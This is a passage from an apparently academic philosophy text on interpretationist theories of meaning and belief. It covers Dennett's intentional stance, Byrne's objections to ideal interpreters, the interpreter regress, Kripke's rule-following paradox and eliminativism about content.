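| A | There is a lion here. | There is a lion in the grass. | Not to meet a lion |
| B | There is a lion here, or a dog in long grass. | There is a dog in the grass. | Not to meet a lion, or a dog in long grass |
| C | There is a lion here. | There is a lion in the grass, and lions look for people in trees. | To meet a lion |

Interpretation B is the only one that makes all of Karl's beliefs true, but it isn't the best. It attributes to him a strange fear of a dog that he is happy to stroke a minute later, and it needs a more complicated rule for the word. Interpretation C is as good as A at explaining why he climbs, since climbing is sensible for someone who wants to meet a lion and thinks lions look in trees. But we expect Karl to want to stay alive, and nothing in his life has given him a reason to think lions look in trees. Interpretation A attributes one false belief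 to him, but we would probably have made the same mistake, because the dog was the colour of a lion and the light was poor.

Climbing the tree isn't enough to show that Karl believes there is a lion. Suppose that he loses 1 unit of utility by climbing, that climbing prevents any attack, and that he would lose 100 units in an attack. If he thinks the probability of a lion is *p*, his expected loss from staying on the ground is 100*p*. He should climb whenever *p* is more than 1 in 100, so he might climb even if he is almost sure that the animal is a dog.

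The shout shows more, because a truthful speaker says there is a lion only if he thinks there is one. But we can use the shout as evidence of Karl's belief only if we know what the word means, and we worked that out by assuming he usually recognises lions and doesn't want to meet them. We can't settle his beliefs, desires or meanings separately, so we have to compare whole interpretations.

### Three ways to predict

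Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, gives the weather as an example. With the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what its designer intended, which is how most people predict what a computer will do when they press a key. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Someone who plays chess against a computer has to do this, because the computer's circuits and program are too complicated to follow. The player might say that the computer wants to get its queen out early.

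In *True Believers*, Dennett goes beyond this practical advice and holds that to believe something just is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts and whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

Dennett imagines a contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can predict everything by physics alone. They listen as a woman talks on the phone to her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will arrive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how anyone could know that the man who got out of the car to buy the wine would get back in. The Martian can predict each movement but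 misses that very different movements would have led to the same result. If the road had been closed, for example, the husband would have taken another one.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett as saying that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, but that we can discern it only by adopting a certain predictive strategy. He contrasts this with a view he calls interpretationism, on which whether someone has a belief is like whether they have style, and the answer depends on what you are interested in. Philosophers today usually use the term for a less relativist view.

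Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains how a pattern can be objective. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, then changes the colour of some dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the program has changed 1 per cent of the dots, we can describe the blocks, which takes a few bits, and list the nine exceptions, which takes about 70. If it has changed 10 per cent, listing the exceptions takes about 420 bits. If it has changed half, describing the blocks and exceptions is no shorter than listing every dot, and the pattern is gone. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

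On this account, beliefs are patterns in behaviour. "He wants to bring home some wine" replaces an enormous list of someone's movements and usually predicts correctly what he will do. The pattern would exist even if nobody had noticed it, so Dennett's defence of its reality weakens the case for needing an interpreter. Interpreters still have some choice, because one may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and another a complicated pattern with few, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about who is right.

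A thermostat is also predictable from the intentional stance. We can say that it wanted the room at 65 degrees, perceived that the room was colder, and so closed the switch. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, answers with what he calls the unity condition. A single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so beliefs and desires add nothing. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers just these cases. What they have in common is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. Bennett also says that explanations by beliefs and desires serve our interests, but whether one mechanism covers the behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

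### Taking the interpreter literally

Byrne asks what follows if the ideal interpreter in Davidson's and Dennett's work is more than a figure of speech. He states the resulting view as a biconditional:

*x* believes that *p* if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter, if there were one, would be disposed to attribute that belief to *x*.

The view is that this holds for every belief and that we can know it without investigating any particular believer. The view would be trivial if the interpreter knew the subject's beliefs by definition, so Byrne rules that out. He compares it to the claim that something is morally good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it to be good. Both claims imply that the judgement and the fact must go together, but not that the judgement creates the fact. Neither claim is relativist, because anyone who disagrees with the impartial observer or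 the ideal interpreter is wrong.

Dennett's interpreter, whom Byrne calls the Homely Interpreter, uses the same methods as the rest of us but never loses concentration or misapplies them. The Homely Interpreter has to watch the subject, if necessary with hidden cameras. Byrne compares interpreting someone from a physical description to judging whether a painting is beautiful from a list of its patches of colour. Davidson's Radical Interpreter works more like a scientist in a foreign country, and Byrne assumes that this interpreter could work entirely from a written record without meeting the subject.

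As Byrne points out, Lewis does not accept the biconditional, because he asks how the physical facts fix Karl's attitudes, not what anyone would judge them to be. Objections to the biconditional therefore don't automatically apply to Lewis.

### Believers whom the interpreter would miss

One of Byrne's strange believers gives off rays that confuse any observer nearby. We can't solve this by imagining the believer without the rays, because in the believer's world certain beliefs might cause the rays. Another believer is too small to see. A third has astonishing powers of perception and believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is watching. If the Homely Interpreter started watching, this believer would notice and lose the belief.

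These cases are a problem for Dennett's interpreter but not for Davidson's, who can work in a laboratory far away. The British philosopher Crispin Wright's work suggests repairing the claim by limiting it to what people would believe *if* an interpreter were present. The third believer is then no longer a counterexample. But the repaired claim doesn't cover what people believe when nobody is interpreting them, and it doesn't help with the rays.

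Byrne's next objection uses a much more ordinary case. You are walking alone through a forest, thinking about Quine, and you notice a rabbit in the grass. You have seen plenty of rabbits, so you don't react, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. For a moment you believed there was a rabbit ahead, but your behaviour was the same as it would have been if you hadn't seen it. An interpreter who knows only what you did has no reason to attribute the belief to you. You may even say later, sincerely, that you saw no rabbits.

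If you had met a hunter just after seeing the rabbit, you might have mentioned it. The interpreter therefore needs to know what you would have done as well as what you did. Byrne replies that nobody who watches a neighbour or visits a foreign tribe has vast knowledge of this kind beyond what they can learn from actual behaviour. An interpreter who had it would no longer be an idealised version of such an observer, and we would lose whatever reason we had to trust its verdict.

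This objection applies to both Davidson and Dennett if they accept the biconditional. It is weaker against Dennett's claim that beliefs are patterns, because the patterns can include what people would do. Someone who would have told a hunter about the rabbit fits the pattern of believing that it was there. Lewis avoids the objection altogether because he counted facts about how Karl would have behaved among the physical facts from the beginning, and no human observer has to be able to discover them.

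Byrne's third problem is that the Homely Interpreter has to understand the subject's language. If we grant that it does, we have already told it a good deal about the subject's beliefs. If it has to learn the language instead, there is no guarantee that it can. An idealised English speaker in China might not be able to learn Chinese by the methods people use to understand their neighbours.

Davidson's interpreter has a method for learning languages, so he is in a better position. He also has an argument that every language is open to it, which Byrne reconstructs as follows:

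1. A language can't be private, so other people must be able to know what a speaker's sentences mean.
2. Our reasons for thinking that we have understood a speaker ultimately come from observation.
3. When we observe a speaker, we observe behaviour.
4. Therefore, people can learn any language by observing someone who speaks it.

Byrne doubts the third premise if "behaviour" means only movements and sounds, because we also see people asking, promising and stating things, and to describe them this way is already to talk about meaning. The conclusion also doesn't follow, because the premises require that someone else could *know* the language, but not that anyone could *learn* it. Human beings learn their languages, but there might be creatures who are born knowing theirs. Finally, even if people can learn a language from its talkative speakers, it may be impossible to learn from a speaker who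 hardly says anything, and the interpreter would then miss what that speaker believes.

Davidson later denied ever arguing that every language must be open to radical interpretation. He said only that radical interpretation is possible for natural languages. Byrne thinks this is hard to reconcile with Davidson's argument against scepticism, which uses an all-knowing interpreter to show that anyone's beliefs must be mostly true. Lewis avoids this difficulty because his theory doesn't require that anyone could learn Karl's language from him.

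### Puppets and look-up tables

All three objections concern beliefs that an interpreter would miss. Byrne objects to the weaker claim that an ideal interpreter's attributions are never wrong, because behaviour can mislead. Someone looks at a cup on a table, says that there is a cup there, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. They might think that the cup is an illusion and not want to reveal that they have seen through the trick. To rule this out, the interpreter again needs to know what the person would have done in other circumstances.

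The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a case in which even this knowledge doesn't seem to be enough. A human body has no brain, and a computer on Mars controls it by radio. The computer contains a huge but finite list of instructions for what a typical human would do, given any past history and present stimulation, so the body behaves exactly like a person in all circumstances. Peacocke thinks the body has no beliefs or desires and is only a Martian puppet.

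Byrne suspects that the Martians' role in the story misleads us. If we shrank the computer and put it inside the skull, the distance and the puppeteers would disappear from the story, but the body would work the same way. Byrne doesn't think this change should affect our opinion of the body's mental life. Even if Peacocke is right, Byrne thinks the case is harmless to interpretationism, because we can tell the interpreter what is inside the body. The case would be a problem only if the Martians' intentions mattered, since the interpreter would then need to know whether the Martians really think or are themselves puppets of Venusians.

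The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation using a table. At each turn, it looks up the whole conversation so far and prints the reply its programmers stored next to it. If the other person could choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would need about 10⁶⁰ entries. Nobody could build this machine, but it is possible in principle, and its answers would be as sensible as its programmers'. Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own.

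If the interpreter sees only the conversation, the machine is a serious problem. Byrne reports that Davidson and Dennett both think the interpreter doesn't need to look inside the subject's head, so they have to say that the machine has beliefs or find something in its behaviour that shows it doesn't. Lewis's physical facts include the table, but his six principles mostly relate beliefs and desires to Karl's inputs and outputs, so they don't clearly exclude the machine. His later view is more useful here, because in 1983 he thought that a good scheme of interpretation should identify attitudes with particular physical states. The machine may have no single state that is its belief that it is raining and that affects its replies about umbrellas, picnics and wet shoes.

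Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, also relies on what is inside the thinker. His theory in the book *The Metaphysics of Representation* had required a thinker's beliefs to correspond one to one with inner states. The philosopher Adam Pautz objected by imagining a human, Sally, and a twin with the same conscious experiences and behavior, but whose hidden processes are those of a neural network. Pautz argued that the twin could surely share Sally's beliefs, even without a separate inner state for each one. Williams accepts that such a twin could have beliefs and drops the requirement.

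He proposes instead that each kind of thinker has its own range of possible interpretations, depending on how it works inside. An interpretation assigns meanings to inner words if the creature thinks in something like sentences, or places to parts of a map if it thinks in something like maps. Sally's range doesn't overlap with that of Block's machine, so no interpretation can be the best one for both.

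This explains why the machine doesn't have Sally's inner words with their meanings, but it isn't enough to show that the machine lacks her beliefs, because Williams allows creatures with different inner workings to believe the same things. He would also have to explain why no interpretation in the machine's own range gives it beliefs as rich as Sally's.

### Correctness without a verdict

Williams defines the correct interpretation of a subject as the one that makes the subject most rational, given the subject's evidence and dispositions to act. This definition doesn't mention anyone's judgement. A rational subject, in this sense, is more than consistent and also responds well to reasons, for instance by believing the best explanation of what they have observed.

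This gives Williams an answer to shifted interpretations, like the one on which "Ann" refers to Ben. Suppose Sally has seen many red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all red balls do. A shifted interpretation replaces redness with some bizarre property that couldn't feature in a genuine explanation. Sally's conclusion would then be much less reasonable, so the ordinary interpretation is better.

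The philosopher Imogen Dickie objects that this works only if redness really helps explain how the balls move. Suppose it doesn't, because a demon with a tennis racket is hitting them on a whim. Redness then explains no more than its bizarre substitute does, but Sally can still think about the ball she is watching. Williams replies that Sally's conclusion, though false, is a good explanation of the evidence she has. To defend this, he has to count the demon's world as abnormal even for people who have always lived there. That is a controversial claim about justification, not about what any interpreter would say.

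Millhouse (2021) revises Dennett's account of patterns in a similar spirit. Millhouse asks how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a certain pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short computer program can do this. Hobbs's rulebook for reading *Paradise Lost* as *Hamlet* would fail this test because it is enormous. The length of the shortest program doesn't depend on whether anyone has written it.

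### What is left for the interpreter

If an interpretation can be correct without anyone judging it to be, interpretationism may not need an interpreter. Brian Ball considers what role an interpreter could still have.

The interpreter might matter because their knowledge is limited, which is how the philosopher Kathrin Glüer reads Davidson. On this reading, people communicate what they mean, so the evidence for it has to be available to an ordinary interpreter, not only to someone who knows everything. Ball disagrees, and imagines creatures much like us who can see ultraviolet light, as bees do. We can't see these colours, but with some knowledge of optics we can work out that the creatures are responding to them. It would be absurd to deny that they have beliefs about ultraviolet colours just because our eyes are worse. And if we may use optics to interpret them, Ball sees no principled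 reason to exclude any other fact.

Alternatively, the interpreter's interests might matter. Noam Chomsky points out that what we call water depends on human concerns. The sea contains far more chemicals besides H₂O than a cup of tea does, but we say that the sea is water and the tea isn't. Dennett's early work suggests that attributing beliefs is useful to people with particular interests and limited knowledge. Williams, whose book Ball quotes, thinks this would be a bizarre account of what beliefs are. What Ann believes would depend on the point of view of Ben, who interprets her. Ben's point of view consists partly of his own beliefs, which would in turn depend on someone else's point of view. Williams objects that this account is both relativist and circular, and concludes that Dennett must have been describing how we attribute beliefs, not what they are.

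Ball thinks that Williams misreads Dennett and that the circularity is harmless, but he agrees that relying on an interpreter's private interests would lead to relativism. Suppose a zoologist who cares about publishing interprets a lion that cares about antelopes. If interests help to determine what the lion thinks, they should be the lion's. The lion's interests are facts about the subject, which any interpreter would have to take into account.

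Ball finds a more promising role in an argument from the philosopher John Hawthorne. An agent who is interested in whether there is an antelope behind the hill is thereby interested in whether it is *true* that there is one. The same goes for any other question, so every agent has an interest in truth. Ball concludes that it is appropriate for interpreters to attribute thoughts that can be true or false, rather than just describe the physics of the subject's brain. One might object that an agent can care whether there is an antelope without having the concept of truth. Ball replies that interpreters don't need the concept, as long as the thoughts they attribute are true or false.

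An interest that all agents share can't make meaning vary between interpreters, just as mass doesn't vary between planets in Hofstadter's analogy. Ball himself says the interpreter's role is methodological and adds nothing to what exists. An interest in truth gives us a reason to ask what Karl's shout means, not just which muscles produced it. But the answer depends on Karl, his companions and the lions, and would be the same if nobody had asked.

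## Who interprets the interpreter

Unlike an ideal interpreter, who can be a figure of speech, an actual interpreter has thoughts. When Karl shouts "Ionlay!" and a companion takes him to mean that there is a lion, the companion has a thought about the shout and about lions. If nothing has a meaning in itself, someone has to interpret the companion too.

This is the regress objection:

1. A thing means something only if an interpreter takes it to mean that.
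2. Taking a thing to mean something is a state that itself has a meaning.
3. So that state has its meaning only if an interpreter takes it to have that meaning.

The interpreter here is an actual person. Whoever interprets the companion is in another meaningful state, and the same reasoning applies to that state. The series of interpretations can go on forever, return to where it started, or stop.

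An endless series isn't contradictory in itself, since every whole number has a successor. But if each state in this series gets its meaning from the next, no state ever gets any, just as you would never get £10 from a friend who had to borrow it from someone who also had to borrow it, and so on without end. There also aren't enough people. The series needs an interpreter for the thought Karl's companion had, for the thought about that thought, and so on, but hardly anyone ever wonders what the companion was thinking.

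In a circle, the companion interprets Karl and Karl interprets the companion. If each one's thoughts mean whatever the other takes them to mean, many pairs of meanings would be consistent. Two cards that both read "The sentence on the other card is true" have the same problem, since both sentences could be true or both could be false, and nothing about the cards determines which. One could add that the right pair of meanings also has to fit the lions and the trees, but then facts about them, rather than Karl and the companion, would determine the meanings.

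If the series stops, the last state means something even though nobody interprets it. Only this outcome requires absolute meaning, and only for that last state. The shout might still get its meaning from that state.

The objection is especially damaging to interpreter relativism. A relativist says that the label on the bottle means "at least two" to the patient, and treats this as a plain fact about the patient. But by the relativist's own principle, the patient's state of mind has that content only for whoever interprets the patient, and the pharmacist and a nurse may interpret it differently. So there is no plain fact even about what the label means to the patient.

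Other views avoid the regress. For Lewis and Williams, the best interpretation of Karl is correct whether or not anyone thinks of it, so nobody has to take his shout in any particular way. Someone who explains meaning by a mechanism that uses a signal can deny that using the signal requires a further meaningful state. Someone who thinks only marks and sounds need an interpreter can end the regress at thoughts.

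The philosopher Paul Boghossian raised a similar objection to Crispin Wright's suggestion that what people mean depends on judgements about what they mean. Littlejohn (2009), in *Content and Justification*, reports Boghossian's reply that judgements can determine content only if some content is independent of judgement.

The popular comparison of beliefs to maps has the same problem. A map of Dublin is about Dublin because its readers take its lines to be streets. If we explain beliefs by calling them maps of the world, we seem to need a reader inside the head, whose own beliefs would also be maps in need of a reader. Philosophers call this a homunculus fallacy, from the Latin for "little man".

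### An interpretation is one more sign

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a famous version of the regress in sections 198 to 201 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Suppose a signpost is shaped like a pointing hand. We go the way the finger points, but a stranger might go from the fingertip towards the wrist. We could add an arrow to show how to read the hand, but the stranger might read the arrow backwards too. In Wittgenstein's words, an interpretation "hangs in the air" along with what it interprets.

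The same goes for any rule. Every action agrees with it on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so it seems to make no sense to talk of agreement or conflict at all. Wittgenstein thinks this paradox rests on a misunderstanding. We gave one interpretation after another, as if each would satisfy us until we thought of the next. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call following the rule or going against it. He proposes to use the word "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another.

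On this account, signposts guide our actions because we have been trained to react to them in a certain way and there is an established custom of using them. Wittgenstein also imagines two people from a tribe that has no games, who sit at a chessboard and go through the moves of a game of chess. If we saw them, we would say they were playing. But suppose they yell and stamp their feet instead, and some set of rules would translate these into the same chess moves. Wittgenstein asks what right we would have to say that they are playing a game. The existence of a translation doesn't seem to be enough, just as Hobbs's rulebook doesn't turn *Paradise Lost* into *Hamlet*.

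Wittgenstein's series stops at what trained people do without consulting a further sign. The signpost would mean nothing without the custom, but a stranger who walks towards the wrist is still wrong. If we count the custom among the facts about the signpost, as we did with the language "gift" belongs to, the signpost's meaning doesn't depend on how any particular walker interprets it.

### 68 + 57

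In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke turned the paradox into an argument that no one means anything by any word. Suppose that you have done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" you have always meant a different function, called quus:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57.
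- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have done fits both functions. For example, 20 and 30 give 50 either way. But if you meant quus, you should answer 5 when asked for 68 + 57. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, and asks only what makes it true that your "+" stood for plus. Unlike Quine, the sceptic lets you cite anything in your mind as well as your behaviour.

You might say that you once gave yourself a rule to add two numbers by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" you may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it, unless it was made from two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. So your rule is one more sign to interpret, like the arrow beside the signpost. A mental picture or feeling that accompanies "+" doesn't help either, because it could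 also accompany quus.

A better candidate is your disposition to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, which you had before anyone asked. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, sets out Kripke's two objections to it. The first is that your dispositions are finite. If you mean plus, there is a right answer for every pair of numbers, including numbers too long to read in a lifetime. The second is that a disposition determines what you will answer, not what you should answer. Suppose you forget to carry when you are tired, and so answer 115. If you meant whatever function your answers follow, 115 would be correct for you when you were tired, and you could never make a mistake.

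One could reply that you mean the function you would follow in ideal conditions, when you are alert and have unlimited time. But the conditions have to exclude every possible source of error, and Boghossian thinks nobody can specify them in purely natural terms, without mentioning what you mean. Littlejohn answers that such conditions might exist even if nobody can specify them.

After ruling out the candidates, the sceptic concludes that no fact about you makes it true that you mean plus rather than quus by "+", or that you mean anything by it at all.

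Someone who agrees with Grice that words get their meaning from thoughts may still object that you had plus in mind. Colin McGinn argued that Kripke never extended the argument to thoughts, and that doing so would be hard. On McGinn's reading, a person uses a word incorrectly if they unknowingly give it a different meaning from before. Concepts can't be misused in this way, because a concept with a different content would be a different concept.

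Boghossian thinks McGinn has misidentified the kind of correctness at issue. If "green" means green, then it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to all others, regardless of what it meant yesterday. Whatever in your head stands for addition must also have conditions of correct use. The sceptic can ask what gives it those conditions, and the answer can't be another thought, or the regress starts again.

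Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the sceptic's conclusion and offers what Kripke calls a sceptical solution. Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism*, says such a solution concedes that there are no real facts about content but gives talk of content a role other than stating facts. Kripke finds this role in a community. Adults say that a child means plus by "+" once the child's answers agree with theirs often enough, and they take it back if the child starts to answer 5. Their practice entitles them to say this, though no fact in the child's mind makes it true.

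The community looks like an interpreter, so we can ask what its members mean. They too have done only finitely many sums, and a function like quus fits all of those sums. If their agreement were what made it true that the child means plus, the sceptic could repeat the argument about the whole community, and the community could never be collectively wrong. Kripke avoids these problems because he does not claim that agreement makes this true. But his solution then explains only when people say that someone means plus, and does not refute the sceptic's conclusion. It also relies on adults judging that the child's answers match theirs, and those judgements themselves have content.

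### Thoughts as the source of meaning

The American philosopher John Searle holds that the series of interpreters ends with minds, which have original intentionality, or aboutness, while texts, maps and programs only derive theirs from minds. Dennett rejects this view, but acknowledges in Philosophy Now's *Minds and Machines* that a thought's aboutness seems more fundamental to many people than a map's or a novel's.

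There is a good reason to agree with Searle. You can know the exact shape of a sentence in a foreign language and still wonder what it means, but you don't notice that you believe it is raining and then wonder whether that belief is about rain. The same ink could have meant something else, whereas a belief has to be about rain to be the belief that it is raining.

Kripke's sceptic would reply that this only describes what we want to explain. The belief that it is raining is about rain, but the sceptic would ask what makes some state of your brain that belief. The regress gives us a reason to think that if anything has intentionality, something has original intentionality. It doesn't show that minds have it, or how they could. Boghossian faces a similar demand for explanation. He concludes that there are facts about meaning that don't depend on anyone's judgement and don't reduce to facts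 of any other kind. Littlejohn notes that Boghossian says little about how this view avoids the problems he raises for its rivals.

### A coin slot in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argues that the aboutness of our own thoughts is as derived as a map's. His main example is the "two-bitser", a device in American soft-drink machines that accepts quarters and rejects most other objects. A quarter puts the device into a physical state that Dennett calls Q. We can say loosely that Q means "This is a US quarter". Some worthless metal discs also put the device into Q, and we call these cases mistakes.

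Nothing inside the device makes it a detector of quarters that sometimes makes mistakes, and not a detector of quarters-or-discs that never does. Dennett thinks that only the purposes of the people who design, own and use it can settle this. Suppose that someone ships the device to Panama and installs it in a machine that takes Panamanian quarter-balboas. These coins have a different design from US quarters but the same size, weight and composition. All three objects in the table put the device into Q, in both countries:

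| What goes into the slot | Q in the United States | Q in Panama |
|---|---|---|
| A US quarter | Correct | Mistaken |
| A quarter-balboa | Mistaken | Correct |
| A worthless disc of the right kind | Mistaken | Mistaken |

The device works exactly as it did before, but what Q means has changed because its users have a different purpose.

Searle can accept all this about vending machines, so Dennett tells a story about a more sophisticated artefact. You plan to hibernate in a capsule until the twenty-fifth century, and you build a robot to protect it until then. Because you can't foresee what the robot will encounter, you design it to assess its surroundings and make its own plans. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot's plans are about power supplies and dangers only because you built it to keep you alive. But according to the biologist Richard Dawkins, organisms are survival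 machines for their genes. If he is right, Dennett argues, our intentionality derives from natural selection as the robot's derives from you. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) quotes a passage in which Dennett says that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper.

Dennett also thinks that our thoughts can be as indeterminate as the state Q. He imagines a tribe whose word for the explosive gas in their marshes is "glug". All the glug they have ever encountered was methane. We show them acetylene, another gas made of hydrogen and carbon, and they call it glug. They are mistaken if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any such gas. Dennett holds that until they learn some chemistry, no deeper fact settles which they mean.

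In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalled being astonished that philosophers dismissed the claim about survival machines as too radical, since he thought the biology behind it was uncontroversial. Nanay disagrees that it is uncontroversial. To derive our intentionality from natural selection, Dennett needs selection to explain why we have it, and some philosophers of biology deny that selection can explain traits in this way.

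Elliott Sober, for instance, argues that selection only eliminates. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait that her brother lacks. The brother dies young, and she passes the trait on to her daughter. The daughter has the trait because her mother had the mutation and passed it on, and she would have had it even if her uncle had lived. Karen Neander replied that this overlooks how, over many generations, each round of selection affects which changes are likely to arise later. Sober also argues that selection explains only how common a trait is in a population, not why an individual has it. Nanay thinks Dennett could accept this, because Dennett needs to explain only why human beings in general have intentionality.

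Nanay points out that even if selection does explain our intentionality, this is necessary but not sufficient for our intentionality to be derived. A student may know French only because of a good teacher, but the knowledge is still the student's own, and we needn't ask the teacher what a French word means to the student. In the Panama case, by contrast, we need to ask about the machine's owners to find out what its states mean. Dennett has to show that the meaning of our thoughts depends on selection the way the meaning of the machine's states depends on its owners.

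Dennett's argument also leaves open how the regress ends. Natural selection has no mind, so it doesn't interpret anything. If it can still give a state in an animal's brain a meaning, the regress stops at a process that isn't an interpreter, and "derived" means only that our thoughts have a history. But Dennett holds that when two accounts of a mechanism's function are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is right. If the best account of a function is whichever one interpreters would give, the regress becomes a circle, because selection produced the interpreters.

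### Patterns that find patterns

Williams and others have charged that Dennett's theory is circular, and Ball reports a reply by the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki. If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, as Dennett holds, we need to say which kind of pattern. Zawidzki's answer is the kind detected by systems that interpret others. Such systems occur in nature, and developmental psychologists study them.

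Suppose Ann watches a cat crouch behind a flowerpot and interprets it as wanting a bird. Her interpretation also has content, so the theory has explained one contentful state by another. For Zawidzki, Ann's interpretation having content means only that her behaviour also shows a pattern that interpreters can detect. Ben can see that she is interpreting the cat, Cal can see that Ben is interpreting Ann, and so on without limit. In Zawidzki's words, "the intentional stance is recursively applicable". On this view, the series has no special first interpreter, and ultimately there are only patterns of behaviour and dispositions to behave.

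Whether this stops the regress depends on what "can" means. If Ann has thoughts only when someone actually detects the pattern in her behaviour, Ben has to detect it, Cal has to detect the pattern in Ben's behaviour, and the regress continues. If it is enough that an interpreter could detect the pattern, Ann has her thoughts even when no one is interpreting her, and the regress stops. Zawidzki's argument from natural selection supports this second reading. He argues that interpreting others would bring no advantage unless the patterns were really there.

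On that reading, interpreters only help us say which pattern we mean. We might explain "red" as the colour that ripe tomatoes look to people with normal sight, but tomatoes don't need anyone to look at them to be red. Zawidzki's reply therefore stops the regress, but only because Ann's thoughts then have their content without an interpreter.

The explanation may still be circular. Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, argues that Dennett can't tell us what it is to adopt the intentional stance. If we can discern beliefs only from that stance, defining it as the stance that lets us discern beliefs is uninformative. Calling it a way of predicting behaviour isn't enough either, because there are other ways. Slors thinks we should instead describe what people do when they use words like "belief" and "desire" with each other. Dennett can't do this, because he thinks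 that animals also adopt the stance and that we can adopt it towards thermostats.

Slors builds on a proposal by Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne, who distinguish two kinds of intentionality. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly is directed at the fly, and would be even if nobody ascribed anything to it. But it doesn't represent the fly as food, or in any other way that could be true or false. Only people who have learned social practices from one another have beliefs with content, and these depend on ascription. If the practices grew out of directedness without content, the first people to ascribe beliefs needn't have had anyone to interpret them. This is a promising way to deny that every act of interpretation depends on another. But it requires an account of how creatures with no contentful states taught each other to have them, and Slors admits that fully describing the practices may be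 unbelievably difficult.

Neander doubts that any position of this kind is stable. In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, she argues that under pressure such views threaten to become the view that minds are not wholly physical, that nothing has content, or that content is a natural phenomenon for science to explain. Zawidzki's reply becomes the third of these once it allows that the patterns exist without their detectors.

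### Denying that anything has content

The regress argument assumes that at least some things have meaning. One could reject this and say that no shout, label or thought has any content. This position is called eliminativism about content, and *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* argues that it deserves to be taken seriously.

Wright (2002), in *What Could Antirealism about Ordinary Psychology Possibly Be*, considers the view that insisting we each simply know we have thoughts is more a protest than an argument. Children who learn to talk about minds learn to make spontaneous claims about their own, and others find that these claims mostly make sense of what the children do. But how we talk about minds may not match what the world is like.

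Boghossian argued in "The Status of Content" (1990) that the denial of content is incoherent. He considers two forms of it. On the first, every sentence that attributes a truth condition is false. Let T be the sentence "'Snow is white' has the truth condition that snow is white". Then, roughly:

1. T attributes a truth condition, so the eliminativist says that T is false.
2. A sentence can be false only if it has a truth condition that the world doesn't meet.
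3. So T has a truth condition, and a sentence that correctly attributes it to T is true.
4. But that sentence also attributes a truth condition, so the eliminativist has to call it false.

On the second form of eliminativism, sentences about content don't try to state facts, so they are neither true nor false. Some philosophers say the same of "Stealing is wrong", which they think expresses disapproval. As Littlejohn explains, Boghossian asks what such an eliminativist means by "true". On a deflationary view, to call a sentence true is just to assert it, so any meaningful sentence of the right grammatical form can be true or false, including sentences about content. If truth is instead a real property of some sentences, there is a fact about whether a given sentence has it. That fact depends on what the sentence means, so there must also be facts about meaning, which the eliminativist denies.

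If this argument works, the conclusion of Kripke's sceptic can't be true. Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism about Content*, replies that the argument describes eliminativists in terms that they reject. A simpler argument makes the mistake easier to see. An eliminativist who says "There are no beliefs" must believe it, so there is at least one belief. But eliminativists wouldn't call their own state a belief. Paul Churchland compared this argument with an imaginary defence of vital spirit, the substance that people once thought made things alive. According to that defence, anyone who denies that vital spirit exists must lack it, and so must be dead and unable to argue.

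In the same way, Devitt thinks that eliminativists needn't call T false. They can say that it has some defect, B, which their own theory of language will describe without mentioning truth or content. For example, a sentence might be B if evidence counts against it. They can also keep the deflationary word "true", which lets people agree with Goldbach's conjecture even if they have forgotten what it is. They would then say that no sentence has a truth condition in the robust sense that explains how language works, but they could still call T false in the deflationary sense. This only repeats that "Snow is white" has no robust truth condition. It doesn't imply that T has one, so there is no contradiction. *Trascendentalismo, contenido semántico y verdad* agrees that one can consistently apply the notion of truth to sentences about meaning while denying that there are contents.

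Devitt's reply defeats the charge of incoherence, but he doesn't think eliminativism is plausible. Its defenders need a way to describe and predict, without mentioning content, what people do and say, and he thinks none of them has come close to providing one. Even the defect B is hard to describe without mentioning content, since evidence of rain seemingly counts against "It is dry" only because of what the sentence means.

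Eliminativism would in any case not help someone who thinks that meaning requires an interpreter. It ends the regress by denying that anyone ever takes a sign to mean anything. The patient would then not have taken the label to mean "at least two", so the label would have no meaning even for the patient.

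## Accounts of meaning that need no interpreter

If a series of interpreters has to stop somewhere, it stops at a state that has meaning without an interpreter. Philosophers disagree about where that meaning comes from. Some think it comes from what causes the state, some from the function the state acquired through evolution or learning, and some from conscious experience. All of these accounts have to allow for error, because a state that was correct no matter what happened wouldn't be about any one thing.

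### Causes and the problem of error

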